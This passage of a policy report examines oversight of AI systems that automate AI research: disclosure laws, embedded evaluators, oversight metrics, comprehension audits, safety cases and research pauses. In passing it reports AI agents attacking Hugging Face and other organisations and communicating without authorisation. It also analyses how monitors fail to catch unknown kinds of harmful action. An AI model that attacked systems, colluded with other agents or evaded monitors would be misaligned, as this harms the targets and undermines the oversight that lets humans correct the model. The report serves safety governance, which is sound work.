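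In line with this distinction, the report recommends that companies give selected government agencies information about a system's abilities and safety measures before using it internally. Companies would also write rules on who may use each system, and set up a board and a technical team to oversee internal deployment. In return, governments could offer access to energy and better security. Clymer and colleagues similarly proposed that governments continuously evaluate internal models and interview technical staff, and that companies quickly disclose any catastrophic risks they find.

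An internal board would be most useful against careless deployment. It would help less against a chief executive who could replace its members, so the government's access matters more for that risk.

### The Georgetown workshop

The information a government should ask for depends partly on how far automation will go, and experts disagree about this. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a closed workshop for experts from frontier companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI*, which the centre published in January 2026, is based on their discussions.

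Toner and colleagues describe four ways that automation could develop:

- AI does more and more of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and people's understanding of the work falls towards zero.
- AI does more and more of the research, but improvements become so hard to find that progress levels off early.
- AI speeds up coding and experiments, while tasks it can't do limit the overall pace.
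- AI takes over existing tasks, but progress keeps creating new ones that require people.

Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced systems or slower progress that would level off. The workshop found that new evidence might not settle the disagreement, because each side could explain away results that seemed to favour the other. At the time, for instance, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Those who expected slower progress could treat this as evidence of limited intelligence, while those who expected rapid progress could treat it as a software problem that developers would soon fix.

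Participants also disagreed about how capable an AI that could automate AI research would be in other fields. Some thought it would be good at almost everything. Others thought it would need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error, before it could do much in fields such as medicine or manufacturing. If the second group is right, controlling an automated AI company would give its leaders less immediate power over everyone else, and governments would have more time to respond.

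Despite these disagreements, there was broad agreement that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for. The report warns that research could speed up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside the company.

### Indicators that would make research more visible

The workshop's participants proposed and ranked signs of how far automation had gone, which the report divides into three groups. Measures of general abilities include whether AI can complete long or poorly defined tasks and learn as it works. Tests of AI research skills range from engineering and experiments to choosing ideas and setting strategy. Signs from inside companies include how they divide research spending, whom they hire, what they delegate to AI, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones.

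The report marks three indicators as both especially valuable and fairly easy to collect: the length of tasks AI can complete, the pace of AI progress, and researchers' own impressions. Tests can give earlier warning than company data about real work, but they are less realistic. In January, there were no known tests of AI's ability to choose ideas or set strategy.

Some of this information has since become public, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures on automation and METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic. This is a considerable improvement on January, but the companies chose what to share and can stop sharing it. Chan and colleagues still listed among the data policymakers need how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems.

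The report cautions that strict legal duties to disclose information could give company lawyers more control over what officials hear. Some participants with government experience said that companies were willing to share information informally. The report suggests that companies could give detailed information to the government and a more general account to the public. That seems a sensible compromise, although officials can rely on informal sharing only while the company wants to cooperate.

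### What current laws require

The table compares three sets of rules. The European Union's rules combine its AI Act with a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose models. California's law is SB 53, and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

| Rules | Is internal use covered? | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
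| EU AI Act and code | Probably, but this is untested | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, if the company develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

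The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and California's law is also in force. New York's law, including its 72-hour deadline, takes effect on 1 January 2027, although WXXI News reported that developers would have to register from November. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028.

Whether the EU rules cover internal use depends on how courts read the AI Act. The Act applies when a company puts a system into service "for own use", which could include using it for research. But it exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption should not cover AI that helps to make commercial models, while Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment. Toner and colleagues add that the Act may not reach internal use outside the EU, which could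 exclude much of the work at American companies.

The California and New York laws explicitly mention internal use. Large developers have to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and send the state a confidential summary of these assessments every quarter. But some duties apply only when a company uses a model "extensively" internally, and neither law defines the word. Developers still have to publish reports on new models only when they release them externally.

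Officials who receive a quarterly summary don't see the test results behind it, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify the summary under either law. EU regulators may see even less of a model that a company never releases. They would mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures, because detailed reports on individual models are due when a company puts a model on the market. The Illinois audits could help if auditors compare what companies report with the companies' internal records.

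Internal systems can also change faster than these reports are published. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then trains further and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it could be much more capable, although no single change met the company's own criteria for a new disclosure. The next quarterly summary might reveal the difference, if the company noticed how much the small changes had added up.

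Incident deadlines are more useful once something has clearly gone wrong. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach at least 29 days after logging it, which would have missed every deadline in the table, although none of these rules applied to the Australian government's systems and the breach may not have been serious enough to trigger them. The deadlines generally start when a company learns of an incident, so they don't shorten the delay in detecting it.

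A decision that leaders make within their authority is unlikely to count as an incident, so it may fall to an employee to report it. California protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. New York's law has no equivalent protection. Even in California, an ordinary engineer who notices something troubling may not be covered, and the protection helps less if AI agents have replaced most of the people who would have noticed.

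### What the September paper asks of governments

Chan and 21 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want governments to require much more information. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft signed the paper in a personal capacity.

The paper says existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in internal research or don't specify what companies should measure. It asks policymakers to consider standard reports to governments and independent auditors covering how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is improving, and how people oversee it. The reports on oversight would explain how a company decides to use an AI system more widely and where AI influences high-stakes research decisions. These reports would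 give outsiders some view of who makes those decisions, which incident reports don't provide.

Governments could also require independent evaluations before internal deployment, or place auditors inside companies. The paper compares such auditors to the inspectors the American nuclear regulator stations at power plants, and to the federal office that supervises national banks. Other proposals would let governments limit how much AI capabilities increase in a given period, pause particular research workloads at data centres, and require isolated environments for some tests. The paper also calls for emergency plans, because governments would have little time to write them once an intelligence explosion began.

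By December 2026, companies had taken voluntary steps towards some of these proposals.

| Proposal | Closest step so far |
|---|---|
| Standard reports on automation and progress | Anthropic and OpenAI publish some of their own figures |
| Independent evaluators inside companies | Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to this |
| Limits on the pace of improvement | Anthropic has announced its 14-day waiting period for new models |
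| Isolated environments for risky work | OpenAI has tightened its isolation rules |

These steps are useful evidence that the proposals are practical. But a company can reverse any of them, and they apply only to companies that chose to take part.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* also reports that both companies have agreed to let independent evaluators examine their models. Evaluators inside a company could ask why a project exists and talk to the staff who run it, which someone who only reads quarterly summaries can't do.

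METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that outsiders can learn a lot from this kind of access, although readers had to trust METR's judgement because of the redactions. An evaluator would be a stronger check on a company's leaders if those leaders could not choose what it sees, end the arrangement or prevent a report from reaching the government. A voluntary agreement may include these terms, but a law could guarantee them.

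On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" AI development. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor and committee could make it harder for a few executives to act without anyone else knowing. However, the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and signing it doesn't show that a company has put these controls in place.

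Giving governments more control would also risk concentrating power. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. Officials could also misuse the most capable AI systems. The paper therefore suggests limits on governments' use of AI, such as publishing information about the systems they use and giving other branches of government AI tools for oversight.

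## Measures to keep oversight in step with automation

Companies could keep oversight in step with automation by measuring how well people follow the research, testing whether they understand it, requiring a safety argument before training continues, or slowing down. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work this year, and OpenAI has begun to write safety arguments. Tests of human understanding are only a proposal, though they deal most directly with people losing track of the work.

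### Measuring oversight

A company may not notice that its staff are checking less or missing more. In their March paper on measuring automation, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics to make this visible. Four are especially relevant to oversight.

| Metric | What the company records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher time | How long staff spend reviewing agents' work, compared with other activities | Time spent is a poor guide to attention |
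| AI use in high-stakes decisions | What AI contributed to each major decision and how people checked it | Staff may understate AI's role |
| Defect retrospectives | Faults in agents' work, by severity, time to discovery and type of review | Nobody can count faults that stay hidden |
| Permission lists | What agents may do, and which actions need human approval | Practice may differ from the written rules |

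Software could measure how researchers spend their time by classifying what is on their screens, though staff may reasonably object. The closest published figure is from OpenAI, which reported in November that the working time its staff spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September. That figure covers all safety research, so it doesn't show how long anyone spends reading agents' work. Agents' running time has meanwhile grown elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

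A company could track high-stakes decisions by adding a few questions to the form that people sign before a large training run. The questions would cover whether AI suggested the options, analysed the evidence or drafted the memo, and whether people adopted its recommendation almost unchanged. Over a year, the answers might show that leaders had come to do little more than sign off on what AI recommended. Some leaders would be reluctant to admit this, so their answers are more useful alongside records of what the agents produced.

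Defect retrospectives come closest to measuring the oversight gap, but they take the most effort. For each one, the company picks a random sample of agents' work, records how people reviewed each item, and tracks which faults people find later. Success rates can't replace these retrospectives. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct.

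Comparing fault rates between reviewed and unreviewed changes can be misleading when staff choose which changes to review. Suppose 3 per cent of the changes that people reviewed turn out to be faulty, but only 1 per cent of those they didn't review. The difference probably arose because staff chose the riskiest changes to review, not because review made the code worse. The company could avoid this problem by choosing at random which changes get a full review.

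Permission lists are easier to produce, since companies already have to decide what agents may do. They also show, before anything has gone wrong, how much a company relies on agents. Without help, OpenAI's agents completed 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one. A company might therefore give agents more freedom to monitor runs than to launch them. If it later lets them launch runs without approval, the list shows the change that day. But a list is misleading if managers routinely grant exceptions or approve requests without reading them.

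### Why a metric alone triggers nothing

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics lag behind events. Suppose 4 per cent of agents' work is faulty in one quarter and 8 per cent in the next, and people find half of the faults in the quarter when agents do the work and half of the rest a quarter later. At the end of the second quarter, the company has found faults in 3 per cent of the first quarter's work and 4 per cent of the second's. The fault rate has doubled, but it appears to have risen by only a third. Comparing the two quarters' work at the same age would reveal the doubling, though the company would still not know how many faults remained.

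Even an accurate and timely metric has no effect unless someone has agreed to act on it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what values of its published automation metrics would lead it to impose any limits. A company could watch its fault rate climb for a year and find a plausible excuse every quarter, such as harder tasks or a new team.

Choosing a limit is difficult. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, yet researchers doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One warned that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the risk people fear. Limits are still worth having, but companies have good reason to revise them often. A company could fully review a random sample of changes that had passed its normal checks, and commit in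 advance to reducing agents' output if more than 2 per cent had serious faults. The figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but managers would find it harder to explain away a limit they had set themselves.

Experiments can give an earlier warning. Chan and colleagues propose controlled tests in which researchers tell an AI system to subvert the work and measure how often the company's oversight catches it. Companies could test whether oversight catches honest mistakes in the same way, by planting a few known faults in a copy of real work and counting how many the reviewers notice. The script that dropped every long solution would be a good fault to plant.

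### Comprehension audits

In October, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits to fill this gap between measuring and acting. The people responsible for a piece of research would have to explain it to outside experts without AI help. If they couldn't, the company would stop work on it until they could.

An audit covers one contribution, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe, no matter how many agents worked on it. The auditors need to be experts in the field, and they first learn the company's systems and follow its projects. They choose some contributions at random and others that, judging by the records, nobody seems to have looked at closely. They study the code, results and history of decisions before telling the team about the audit, then call a meeting at short notice.

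The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles the oral defence of a thesis. The auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail. Staff may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse anything or compose answers. At least one person must be able to answer each important question, but it need not be the same person every time. The auditors also look for evidence that this person understood the work when the team approved it.

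The required depth varies. The team must thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the research process, and be familiar with the findings and their analysis. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because the field as a whole often can't. There are three grades:

- **Pass:** the team can answer adequately on every aspect the auditors examine, though it may have minor gaps.
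- **Conditional pass:** the team has a gap in a less critical area, or has just lost an expert, and gets a deadline to fix the problem.
- **Failure:** the team lacks significant understanding of something important.

After a failure, the company pauses development of the contribution and the release of anything that depends on it, including internal releases. The pause ends when the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. If a unit fails repeatedly, the company suspends its authority to release anything, withdraws the affected releases and adds safeguards. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Individuals face no discipline, which should make them more willing to admit what they don't know.

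In the mathematics example, an auditor would probably ask how the agent chose its 200 test problems. If nobody could say, the team might fail, and the company would keep the long solutions for now. But a research lead who knew that few of the problems needed a long solution, and had decided this didn't matter, could pass, because the grading rules treat errors of scientific judgement as a subject for recommendations, not as a lack of understanding.

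An audit makes it more likely that somebody will question a result, but it doesn't replace an expert who checks whether the result is right. This limitation is serious because, in the study by Kirgis and colleagues described earlier, the agents' worst mistakes were poor choices of evidence and conclusions that went too far. A person could fully understand a result with these flaws and still believe it.

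### How many audits a company needs

Auditors can examine only a small sample of the work. Suppose a team would fail the audit for a share f of all contributions, and auditors pick n contributions at random. Each audit has a probability of 1 − f of finding no failure, so if the failures are independent, n audits all find none with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance D of finding at least one failure is therefore:

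D = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Rearranging gives (1 − f)^n = 1 − D. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of audits:

n = ln(1 − D) ÷ ln(1 − f)

If 5 per cent of contributions would fail, the company needs 45 audits for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, since n = ln(0.10) ÷ ln(0.95) ≈ 44.9. The table gives the number for other cases. Bodkin and colleagues calculated the last three rows, and the first row uses the same formula for a rarer failure.

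| Share of contributions that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The audits are good at detecting a general loss of understanding. If staff no longer understood 25 per cent of their work, 17 audits would almost certainly reveal it. The audits are much worse at finding a particular flaw. If a company had 1,000 contributions a quarter and nobody properly understood 50 of them, 45 random audits would find about two of the 50. Auditors can find more by following up warning signs, such as a large change that people approved within minutes.

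The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only 70 per cent, the company would need 65 audits instead of 45 for the same 90 per cent chance. Clean results would then be less reassuring, and the company wouldn't know this unless it had also tested the auditors.

### Objections to the audits

Staff could cram before auditors question them. With a few days' notice and an AI tutor, an engineer could learn a lot about code she had never read. Short notice and unexpected follow-up questions make this harder, and auditors can compare her answers with records from the time of approval. Cramming would at least leave somebody who understands the work, but it would hide that nobody had understood it when it was approved.

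Keeping auditors independent is harder. An auditor who depends on the company for fees or continued access has a reason to be lenient. Few organisations have the necessary expertise, and they have only a few frontier companies to work with. Bodkin and colleagues think the best protection would be a law that requires audits and prevents the company from choosing its auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to embedded evaluators, who could carry out these audits, but neither agreement includes testing what staff understand.

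The direct cost of the audits looks small. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 auditor hours and 150 staff hours, not counting onboarding and access setup. At the same rate, 45 audits would take about 2,000 auditor hours and 300 staff hours. A company that spends thousands of dollars a day on agents for its busiest researchers can afford that. Failed audits would cost much more. If the team behind a new training recipe failed its audit, the company might have to delay its next model.

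Competition is probably the strongest objection to these audits. The more a failed audit would set a company back, the more pressure it faces to soften the questions or narrow the definition of an important gap. A company that audits honestly could also fall behind one that doesn't. Rules that applied to every frontier company would remove most of this disadvantage, but companies might abandon voluntary audits after the first failure that delays a major release.

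No company has reported a pilot. Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rules as immature, and they want two auditors to grade each audit separately and agree at least 90 per cent of the time. Even then, a pilot that found no gaps could mean either that the staff understood their work very well or that the audit was too easy. One way to tell would be to question a few teams about contributions they had never worked on, since those teams should pass only if the audit is too easy.

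### Minimum safeguards and their deadlines

A company could adopt good safeguards and still adopt them too late. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues therefore linked four recommendations to two levels of automation. The first is the point mentioned earlier, when a company would lose more productivity without its agents than without half its engineers and researchers. By then, it should:

- thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how its systems are trained and tested;
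- be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

The second threshold is more extreme, and companies may never reach it. It requires that agents could improve AI to catastrophic levels quickly, for instance within a year, with help from only a handful of people with general technical skills. Catastrophic here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents would also have to manage this with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. By that point, a company should:

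- quickly tell its government about any potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from automated research;
- have security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers, insiders and AI systems from stealing its critical software.

OpenAI may be close to the first threshold, although the evidence is rough. It asked research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount, compared with the 50 per cent that the threshold specifies. People are not very good at answering hypothetical questions, and losing colleagues for three months is easier than losing them for good.

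Clymer and colleagues also warned that most of the safety practices would take more than two years to prepare. A company that started when they published in April 2025 would not have those practices ready until after April 2027.

The recommendations have no enforcement mechanism. Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and no company is bound by them. Clymer and colleagues also don't explain how anyone would establish that a company thoroughly understands its own research. Comprehension audits could test this.

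### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case requires a company to argue that its work is safe before going ahead, so that nobody has to prove it dangerous afterwards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This would move the check from release to training, the stage at which the July incident happened.

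*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, gives the fullest account of the proposal. The proposal requires the training team to show that it has looked for data and tasks that could teach the model to misbehave, that the model can't get out of its isolated environment, and that monitors can catch known kinds of misbehaviour.

Someone else then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time, the affected training stops automatically. The company must also have a plan to pause every affected run if a new discovery undermines the case.

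The leaders in charge of a run would be responsible for its safety case, and this would count in their performance reviews. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026), the company should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's output. This would help with flaws that spread from one model to the next, because the affected work has to be found before it can be repaired.

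Some of these rules address this year's failures better than others. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff responded to the alarm about unauthorised communication between agents but let the evaluation continue. A rule that stops training only when nobody acknowledges an alarm would not have helped. The dissent report might have helped, had its writer asked what would happen if the agents began working together.

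OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" that it is building towards, but acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is a challenge because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It also said it now trained frontier models without live internet access and regularly had its strongest models test the barriers. These are substantial changes, but outsiders still can't tell how strong the arguments in the safety cases are. Bodkin and colleagues noted in October that nobody had yet demonstrated a related kind of safety case, which would show that control measures are enough to make a potentially misaligned model safe to use.

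### What a safety case cannot show

A safety case can only cover hazards that somebody has thought of. Suppose a share k of a model's harmful actions belongs to known types, and the monitor catches a share c of these and a share u of all others. Then:

share of harmful actions caught = k·c + (1 − k)·u

The company can estimate how often the monitor catches known types of harmful action by testing it on examples. It can't measure how often the monitor catches unknown types, or what share of harmful actions belong to known types, because it has no examples of the unknown ones. Suppose the monitor catches 95 per cent of harmful actions of known types and 20 per cent of the rest. It would then catch 80 per cent of all harmful actions if four-fifths were of known types, but under 58 per cent if only half were, and the company would report 95 per cent in its safety case either way.

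The formula also leaves out hazards that involve no harmful action. In a safety case for the next large run, reviewers would check the mathematics data for anything that might teach the model to cheat. They would find nothing wrong, because the problem is what the data lacks. Once they knew about the problem, they could add a check for missing material to future safety cases.

Safety cases depend on human understanding in another way. If agents run the tests, analyse the results and draft the argument, the leaders with a veto may be judging a document that nobody at the company could defend. Clymer and colleagues advise against relying on AI to assess safety evidence unless there is a compelling reason to trust the AI. A company could therefore subject the safety case to a comprehension audit, in which its human authors must explain the evidence to people who want to find fault with it.

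### The pauses of 2026

Slowing down gives people time to catch up or build better safeguards. OpenAI paused several kinds of work after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It first shut down the service that ran code during training, then brought it back with tighter restrictions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security caused significant costs and delays. The table shows the main pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic and what was known about them as of early December.

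| Company | What it paused | When | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | Over |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Restarted |
| OpenAI | Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | From August | Many jobs still on hold in mid-August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | From late September | Probably resumed, at least in part |
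| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From late September | Held back as of 18 November |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in the summer | Apparently over |
| Anthropic | Main training of its next model | From November | Postponed until January |

It is unclear whether OpenAI's September pause has ended. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that in November the company's staff were discussing the ideas behind a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests that training has resumed, although some of the model's training may have happened before the pause. According to the same article, OpenAI's models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, slightly faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the industry's best models since late 2024.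 The pauses have therefore not visibly slowed the company yet, but a slowdown would appear in this kind of index only after a delay.

A short pause does little to help people catch up on reading. In the earlier example, the five engineers could read 100 changes a week and left 300 unread each week. If the agents stopped for two weeks, the engineers could read 200 old changes, less than one week's backlog. A pause is more useful if the company spends it fixing the cause. OpenAI used its two weeks to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring, which should continue to help now that training has restarted.

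### Where the computing power went

OpenAI's August restrictions on Astra, described earlier, show how easily research can move to other models. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, Astra-class models lost 59.2 per cent of their processors in a week. Other models gained 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the decline.

These percentages also give the rough size of each share. If other models had R times as many processors as Astra at the start, then 0.172 × R = 0.85 × 0.592, so R is about 2.9.

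| Out of every 1,000 processors | Before | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 255 | 104 |
| Other models | 745 | 873 |
| Total in use | 1,000 | 977 |

The computing power used for Astra work fell by more than half, but the total fell by only about 2 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* said that the computing power had moved to other work. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion and said that debates about the pace of AI should also consider how companies use computing power when new rules bar its original use.

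As OpenAI intended, the restriction still greatly reduced the use of a model with dangerous cyber skills in environments that were not secure enough. OpenAI also gave safety work priority when moving jobs to the secure environments. The data give reason to doubt only that limiting one model will slow research in general or free staff to check it. They cover one week and one type of training, after an earlier round of restrictions had already reduced Astra's share.

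A company that wanted to slow research as a whole would have to limit its total computing power for capabilities research, or reserve the freed processors for a specific purpose, such as monitoring or repeating important experiments to check the results.

### The case for and against pausing alone

The main argument against a pause by one company is that its competitors will carry on. If they are less careful, the result could be equally capable systems with weaker safeguards. The paused company would also lose revenue and perhaps some of its influence over industry standards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that OpenAI said its own pause in training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage.

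Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI, for example by securing infrastructure and stopping rogue agents (quoted in Willison, 2026). But he adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" and calls racing ahead at all costs absurd. His argument also depends on the defensive systems being trustworthy, which is hard to establish if nobody understands how they were made.

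A company has the strongest case for pausing unilaterally when it knows its own safeguards have failed. A competitor's progress doesn't make a faulty test environment safer, and OpenAI's agents were attacking real organisations. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Sam Altman presented the August pause in this way, saying it followed from the company's commitment to step in when its models' capabilities began to outpace its ability to make them safe.

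A pause can also set a company back much less than critics suggest. A company three months ahead of its rivals can stop for two weeks and still be well ahead. Pausing may also avoid a worse delay later, since an incident can shut down far more work than a planned pause, and retraining a flawed model could take months. The competitive argument is much stronger against a pause of six months or a year, during which the company could lose its lead while its rivals' systems became just as dangerous.

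One company's pause may also encourage others to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down this year, but each had its own incidents to deal with, so there is little evidence that either followed the other. Neither company wants to rely on such informal restraint. In Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on what AI systems can do.

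On 1 December, the same news summary reported another OpenAI proposal, in which companies would agree on capability limits and show that their safeguards worked before exceeding each one. Shared limits would remove much of the disadvantage of stopping alone. OpenAI wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model, and suggests measuring progress partly by how accurately models predict text. It has not yet said where the first limit should be or what a company would have to do to pass. A check on monitoring would not cover whether people understand the research unless the companies agreed to test that too.
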